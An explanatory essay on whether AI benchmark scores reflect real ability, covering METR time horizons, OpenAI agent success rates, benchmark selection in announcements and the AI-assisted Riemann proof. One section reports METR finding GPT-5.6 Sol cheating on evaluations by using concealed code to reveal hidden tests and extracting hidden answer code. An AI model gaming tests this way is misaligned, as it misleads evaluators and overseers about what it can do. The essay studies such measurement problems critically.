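ARC-AGI-3's new format removed this advantage at first. Developers have since had time to prepare for it, and Opus 5 is the first model to raise serious suspicion that they did. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and it scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 had about a month earlier. The Decoder reports that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump and that targeted training is a plausible cause. It also reports that Opus 5 gained less on Witness, a private benchmark of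 puzzle games.

If practice explained part of the jump, we would expect a smaller gain on a similar private test. But ARC-AGI-3's scoring also exaggerates improvement. A model that goes from using eight times as many actions as a human to using twice as many raises its score from 1.6% to 25%, so the same change in ability could produce very different gains on two tests. The suspicion about practice applies equally to Astra, which came out even later. A more direct test would keep the ideas in the games but change their form, for example by using a board of hexagons or describing each position in words. People would need a little time to adjust, but a model whose skill came mostly from practice with square grids would do much worse.

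### An engine built for 60 known tasks

In November 2026 Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced a score of 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks from 11 scientific fields. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best of 18 combinations of model and agent software had scored 55.84. Each task comes with four levels of guidance, to test how well a system performs as people give it less instruction.

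| Guidance | Unizen AI's engine | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.87 | 72.29 |
| Name of the method only | 79.87 | 49.57 |
| Objective and data only | 79.92 | 51.60 |
| Objective and data, with distracting information | 79.77 | 50.41 |

The engine's scores hardly change because it doesn't read the guidance. Unizen AI worked out a method for each task in advance and wrote it as a separate piece of code, which runs without using a language model. Since the engine already contains the method, withholding the guidance can't show whether the engine would have found the method on its own. The company acknowledges this and describes the steady scores as a property of the design.

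Unizen AI also did the scoring itself, using the benchmark's public software and tasks whose reference answers are public. It declined to submit the engine's outputs for an official score on the private set, citing its intellectual property. The published systems were general-purpose models that had to work out each task during the test. They could at least attempt a 61st task from a new area of chemistry, but Unizen AI's engine would have no code for it until somebody wrote some.

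This suggests judging who does the adapting by what people must rebuild by hand when the task changes. Astra with the Provider Adapter needs no rebuilding for a new ARC game, while the ASI-Bench engine needs a new method and new code for a new task. The answer also depends on the size of the change. If a pharmacy wanted Astra to check prescriptions, somebody would have to connect it to the patient records and decide which actions it may take, so buyers should ask about the kind of change they expect.

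Rebuilding by hand can still be worth the money. Unizen AI estimates that its engine ran all 60 tasks for $0.20 on a laptop, while the top-scoring published combination cost about $1,550 per run, or roughly $26 a task. The $0.20 excludes the labour of writing the code. Suppose that labour costs $4,000 a task, an invented figure, and that both systems do the job well enough. The hand-built code then becomes cheaper after about 155 runs of the same task. A company that runs the task 50 times a month and never changes it would break even in the fourth month. If the task changed every month, the company would pay $4,000 a month for new code to avoid a bill of about $1,300.

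## Does success on tests carry over to real work?

The cost comparison between Unizen AI's engine and the general-purpose agents assumed that both did the job well enough, which a test score often can't show. Real jobs tend to last longer than test questions and have no answer key, and the person who sets them may not have said exactly what they want. The time horizon addresses the difference in length by measuring how long a task a model can complete.

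### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the original method. METR took 170 software and research tasks and used skilled people to estimate how long each one takes somebody who knows the field but not the particular project. It ran 12 models on the tasks, then fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

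P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a task's human time equals h, the formula gives 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. A 40-hour task is two doublings longer, so the formula gives a success rate of σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours. A company could truthfully advertise its horizon as either 10 hours or 2 hours. Even an 80% success rate means one failure in five, which may be fine for drafts checked at a glance but not for prescriptions.

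METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 10-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 10 hours.

The figures for long tasks are the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the new version, with no change to the model. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

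### How cheating moved one model from 11 hours to over 270

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

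| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, these rates give horizons of about 12, 45 and 99 hours. Results on the short tasks do little to reduce this spread, because a strong model passes nearly all of them however cheating is counted.

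METR's usual method is the better choice for somebody who wants working software, since a program that passes only because the agent read the tests may not work. But that method can understate the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task without one. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would measure that ability better than any scoring rule. METR regards none of the three figures as robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

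### METR's November 2026 report

The best models had nearly outgrown the collection of tasks, so the obvious remedy was to add longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

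METR also added work that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on the evaluation-design tasks, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below the bar.

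A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, whereas it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Even in programming, automatic checks miss things people care about. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. The page gives little detail, so the exact share is uncertain.

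METR never claimed that the horizon measured work in general. Its paper introducing the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), noted that AI systems could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents, and calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

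For comparison, Naam estimates what METR's method would give. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was four hours, and among the models METR had tested, the horizon doubled with every five additional points on the Epoch index. A model ten points higher would therefore get 16 hours. Estimates made this way are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

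OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how often AI agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly unnoticed failures, the published success rates are too high. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

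In November, OpenAI published a longer series of results in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the new rates as the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The other rows come from fitting METR's curve to those two rates, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

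| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures extend it far below the shortest task in the data. The October figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but he used more of the data and a correction, so the agreement is partly luck. The difference between the last two rows is more interesting. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast is based on the 80% figures from June to October. The claim may be true of those figures but still poorly describe how agents are doing on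 tasks of several hours.

The two horizons can diverge like this if some failures don't depend on a task's length. An unclear request or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a ten-hour one. Such failures make an 80% success rate hard to reach on tasks of any length, however much the model improves.

### How much of the gap is real?

Naam himself raises the objection that experts work faster than METR's reference workers. Suppose a contractor needs five hours to repair a program, mostly because she has never seen it before, and an employee who wrote half of it needs thirty minutes. An agent that can barely manage the repair has a horizon of five hours on METR's scale and thirty minutes on OpenAI's. The two figures describe the same ability in different units. Naam estimates that experts are up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about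 3 and 4, and models that double their horizon every four months would close gaps of that size in six to eight months. He is right that this doesn't explain all of the gaps, but it may explain most of them.

Staff also give agents tasks that are ambiguous or impossible. METR tries to exclude these, and no employee would succeed at them either. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible as given, the 80% horizon from the rough calculation above would rise from 16 to about 44 minutes. Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure for such tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That seems reasonable, though an ambiguous task isn't necessarily impossible. A good colleague would ask what the researcher meant, so an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job.

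METR's original tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. Both results can be correct, but only OpenAI's figures measure how often an agent succeeds on work at OpenAI.

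The mix of real tasks also changes over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Such changes can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of clear tasks and 30% of vague ones, and staff give it equal numbers of each, so its average is 55%. Later it succeeds on 90% and 40%, but staff now trust it enough that four-fifths of their requests are vague. The average drops to 50% although the agent has improved at both. Testing the old and new models on the same sample of past requests would avoid the problem.

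An agent with a low rate of unaided success can still be useful. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check each result, each attempt saves about an hour on average. If checking takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but the result suggests that checking is often quick enough for the model to save time.

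### Experiments with working programmers

People's impressions of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. The best evidence is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

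Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in METR's measurements, so this is a clear case of a model with a respectable horizon failing to make skilled people faster. The programmers knew their projects well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they had high standards for code. The result is weak evidence about people who are new to a project, and the models are now old.

In February 2026, METR described a problem with its follow-up. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Programmers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the missing tasks are probably ones where AI helps a lot, so the true saving is likely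 larger than these estimates.

Impressions and measurements have also differed at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a study of the company that METR published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with access to internal data. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR called very weak evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

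If that is right, agents can speed up research a good deal even when they rarely finish long tasks unaided. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also depends on an index of easily verified tasks, which METR says may exaggerate the real improvement. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain it, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

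### More code, fewer extra products

A company that writes code faster may not produce more software that people want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Poor code could produce this pattern, but so could perfectly good code. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total work drops to

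0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was. The team can then make about 30% more releases. The 36% is invented, but it shows that a large gain in one part of a job can become a modest gain overall without any fault in the AI's work. The flat downloads need a further explanation, perhaps that users had little need for the extra releases.

The same caution applies to measures of how much agents work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Researchers were also running more experiments, but they had much more computing power.

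Research offers a more direct test, because experts can judge the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge too harshly when someone else answers their question differently.

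### A model that solves hard problems and annoys its users

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who collects scores and user reactions for new models, reports that it was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using OpenAI's own memory-management features. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch index and scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. One user said it finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5.

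Most reactions were nevertheless negative. Every, a company that tries new models on its own writing, design and programming, said nobody on its 30-person team who tried Astra switched back to it. The team found Astra's writing worse than before, and said the model stopped too soon when asked to build a complete program. Zvi thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

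A mathematical problem usually states exactly what counts as a solution. A request like "Make this report better" leaves that open, so a model can do impressive work that isn't what the user had in mind. The benchmarks on which Astra leads mostly define success as clearly as a mathematical problem does, so its high scores don't conflict with its reception.

The reactions are weak evidence about how common the trouble is, because people volunteered them and knew which model they were using. They also conflict, as some users called Astra a clear writer or an excellent code reviewer. On an alignment measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it scored 37.6%, compared with a previous best of 9.3%, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A fairer comparison would give several models the same real requests and ask the people who wrote those requests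 to choose between the results without knowing which model produced each one.

Several users found that Astra worked well when another model gave it a narrow assignment, which suggests it can often do the work once somebody has made the request precise. Another user said that it refused to do mathematics at first and became good at it after an update, which also suggests the problem was the model's behaviour rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

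### Missing ability, unreliability or slow organisations

When a model does well on tests but disappoints at work, it may lack an ability the work requires, or have the ability but use it unreliably. It may also do the work well in an organisation that hasn't yet changed enough to benefit. Each problem needs a different remedy, and an average success rate doesn't show which one is present.

Repeating the same tasks helps to distinguish a missing ability from unreliability. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts at ten tasks. The first solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, while the second solves every task about six times in ten. The first probably lacks something that the four tasks need, and the second is unreliable. If someone can easily recognise a good answer, three attempts per task would raise the second agent's success rate to 1 − 0.4³,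 or about 94%, but leave the first agent's at 60%.

Failure on every attempt isn't quite enough to show that an agent lacks an ability, because it may have been missing a file, a permission or a clear instruction. The evaluator should supply these and try again. In the terminal experiments, agents regained much of their lost success when they were told what had changed in their surroundings, and the same approach would work on OpenAI's failed tasks. TechRadar reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference software, the programs that run finished models. The difference may come from ability, how well researchers explain each kind of task, or how long the tasks are. Rerunning the failed programming tasks with complete instructions would show how much the explanations matter.

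The failures on judgement tasks look more like a missing ability than occasional carelessness. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues two different models fell short on the same paper. If the models were only occasionally careless, a few of their results should have been good. The ability may be only partly missing, since the newest models came close to METR's standard.

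Slow organisations can explain little of the gap that Naam describes, because OpenAI's figures measure whether an agent completed a task, regardless of whether a manager later used the result. The company's habits could still affect the figures in one way, since researchers who learn to write clearer requests would raise the success rate without any change to the model.

The organisation is a much more likely cause of the gap for the programmers whose code tripled but whose releases did not. Reviewers could grade AI-written and human-written changes without knowing which was which. If the AI-written changes are as good but wait three weeks for approval, the approval process is causing the delay. A company could then give more reviewers to randomly chosen teams while every team keeps the same model. If releases rise only in those teams, the model was already good enough to support more releases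 than the company was making.

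## How results turn into headlines, and which headlines held up

Most people learn how a model did on a test from the company's announcement or a news story about it. The result can change along the way without anyone saying anything false. The company decides which tests to mention and how to run them. Reporters then shorten the account, drop qualifications and often add a comparison with an older figure.

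### Which tests companies mention

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined how 11 prominent developers presented their models in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the press releases and company blogs for 139 releases, leaving out technical papers. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones.

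Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, but the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16.0%. Someone who tries to compare two companies' models from their announcements may therefore find few tests in common.

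Developers also disagree about what a test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Programming takes reasoning, so the labels aren't false, but a reader who sees "coding" rise in one announcement and "reasoning" in another may count the same improvement twice. GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, was built to help researchers study how to supervise models whose answers most people can't verify, and 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. A company that cites a high score as proof of general knowledge is claiming much more than the questions cover.

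Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of very hard questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that. New benchmarks usually spread during their first year, so the criticism may still have had some effect.

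Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly made itself and then used on its own model. They conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their data are better evidence that companies report different benchmarks than of why they do. A small model for phones and a large programming agent need different tests, and tests of agents were new in 2025, so some of the differences would exist even if every company chose its benchmarks scrupulously. One author alone sorted the benchmarks into categories, which the other two then reviewed, but the counts of how many developers mentioned each benchmark don't depend on those categories. Baack's co-author Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, which is part of one of the companies in the study.

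The study could not cover results that companies obtained but did not publish. Leaving these out can seriously mislead readers, even when every published figure is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and each developer runs both of them on the same 20 benchmarks. By luck, each model leads on about ten. If each developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its own model leads, both announcements will show the developer's model winning every time.

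A missing score is hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) discusses two models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers report no score on GPQA Diamond. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and didn't publish the result, so the missing scores aren't evidence of bad results.

### The mistake in "99.9% against 7.8%"

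When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many news stories compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses, and only Astra's kept the model's private reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and acknowledges that TNW had published it too. A follow-up TNW story had relied on the same comparison to describe Astra as level with humans.

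With the standard harness, the two models scored 62.7% and 7.8%. That is a gain of 54.9 points, compared with 92.1 in the headlines, so about 40% of the headline gain came from changing the harness. Giving both models the newer software would also be fair, but it would require a score for Sol on the same games. That comparison would probably also show a smaller gain than the headlines did, because Sol's score on the public games roughly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history.

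The like-for-like gain is smaller than the one claimed, but TNW still calls it "an enormous jump". TNW also reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' composite index, the same as the model it replaced. A writer could have accurately reported an eightfold improvement or none at all, depending on which test they chose.

The figures in OpenAI's launch post also changed after publication. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell.

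Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call this "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a milder explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. TNW thinks the edits mostly favoured Astra, but the ones it lists are more mixed. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up, and Sol's higher score made Astra's improvement over it look smaller.

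OpenAI reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch, but as 99.99% in the published post. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at the "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high", the best of six settings. OpenAI may have replaced one setting's score with the other's. The change added only about a point here, but picking the best of six could add a lot on a test where scores vary more from run to run. Chen suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure, so that readers can tell whether the company corrected an error or chose a different result.

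### "Solved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, many of them still unsolved. In autumn 2025, researchers at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had actually searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that had been overlooked.

The announcement could mislead people even though it was literally true. "GPT-5 found solutions to ten open problems" is true if "found" means that it located existing solutions and "open" means that the keeper of the list didn't know of any. Nearly everyone would take the sentence to mean that GPT-5 had produced new proofs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later explained that the point was how such tools help researchers navigate and connect what is already known. Finding a forgotten proof can save a mathematician months of work, but it is a different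 ability from producing a new one.

On 30 November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. The proof was new, and the company had confirmed it with proof-checking software. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, called the result quite impressive but pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of the problem's two versions. The mathematician Terence Tao traced the two versions to Erdős, who had stated the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, though human experts had missed this for years.

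The claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems failed, while Harmonic's claim held up in a reduced form. The proof-checking software confirmed that Aristotle's argument proved the statement it was given, but could not show that Erdős had probably meant a harder one. Bloom concluded that the case was a good example of AI finding easy solutions, not of AI solving a hard open problem by itself. That was a fair judgement of Aristotle's proof, but it was soon out of date as a description of the field. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people using AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and November 2026.

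### A partial result in August 2026

Headlines about AI featured the Riemann hypothesis three months before anybody proved it. Anthropic had published a paper by an unreleased version of Claude, which staff had asked to attempt the hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Claude instead improved a lower bound in a closely related question, from 41.6% to 67.2%. It quotes Anthropic as saying the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

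The qualification is in Anthropic's post and in the body of the article, but not in the article's title, which is all that many people read. Scientific American ran a correction telling readers that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier, and that mathematicians were impressed by what Claude had done. The correction is a good model because it rejected the inflated claim and kept the real result. It also seems to have been right about the technique. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, later gave a timeline for his proof that begins with work by OpenAI in October, not with the August paper.

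### Who checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where this sum has no finite value. Riemann conjectured that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2,

where Re(s) is the real part of s. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

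Alpöge published the argument as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language. After problem 124, an obvious worry was that he might have proved something easier than the real hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, more than a year earlier. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), members of the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

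A small program called the kernel checks each step against Lean's basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel could have a bug, so the checkers also used versions written in other programming languages, which are unlikely to share the bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The checkers ran them on an export of the proof that could not execute any code, in case something in the original files interfered with the software.

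The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed one joint statement, although Mint's title suggests that they confirmed the proof separately. In another check, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an extra axiom could have assumed the conclusion. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) describes a team that compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines and also judged it correct. That is less than half a percent of the original, so most of the length that many headlines mentioned seems to have been padding.

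Very strong evidence therefore supports the claim that the Riemann hypothesis has a correct formal proof. Sutherland's checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but it remains unproved for other L-functions. Alpöge wrote only that he expects to prove a further extension with more time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis and still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate doubt about the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

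The reported length of the work with Claude, a smaller detail, held up less well. Mint and other outlets put it at more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times later reported that Alpöge had apologised for a joke about that figure. It is unclear whether the figure itself was the joke. The proof's correctness does not depend on it, but many stories had already stated it as fact.

### How much of the proof was Claude's?

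Headlines differed in whom they credited for the proof. Techno-Science's title credits only an AI, and Datta's calls the proof "Claude AI-led". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* credits only the human. Hindustan Times' title begins *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* and later mentions him.

Nearly everything known about what Alpöge and Claude each did comes from Alpöge's four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The approach builds on a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced that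 technique with a series of linked transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed √X transformations, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He concedes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense. By his account, Claude did more than routine work, but it didn't prove the hypothesis alone. Alpöge, a very able number theorist who had said after leaving Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve this problem, chose the direction and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks.

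Lean can't check Alpöge's account of who contributed what, and he works for the company whose model he praises. But the account gives Claude much of the credit he could have claimed for himself, which makes it more believable. Records of the six weeks of work would be better evidence.

Staff asked Claude to try the problem in August and it did not find a proof, which gives a rough comparison. But the later attempt differed in more than Alpöge's guidance. He used an internal version of Claude that may have been stronger, and OpenAI had announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic could measure what the human added by giving the same model a set of unsolved problems, with and without a mathematician's guidance, and publishing the failures along with the successes.

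Outside experts have begun to judge how original the argument is. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the new proof seemed completely different at first glance. His colleague James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. If mathematicians find new concepts in it, the proof will be better evidence that Claude can go beyond what it has read. Even then, Understanding AI cautions, the ability might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. The checkers certified only a theorem about the zeta function, though NDTV reports that Elon Musk responded to the proof by welcoming the world to the "Singularity".

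### What a motive can tell us

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the announcement. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* notes that the announcement came one day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. Outsiders can't verify his motives, but they can check the files if they have enough computing power.

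An announcement, like a test score, is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a claim seems 10% likely beforehand. If the company announces 90% of its real breakthroughs and 10% of its false ones, the announcement makes the claim 50% likely. If the company is so eager for publicity that it announces 90% of both, the claim stays at 10%. A motive can make an announcement worthless as evidence, but the announcement makes the claim less likely only if the company announces a larger share of its false breakthroughs than of its real ones. To get beyond 10%, somebody has to check the claim, as the Lean community did within a day.

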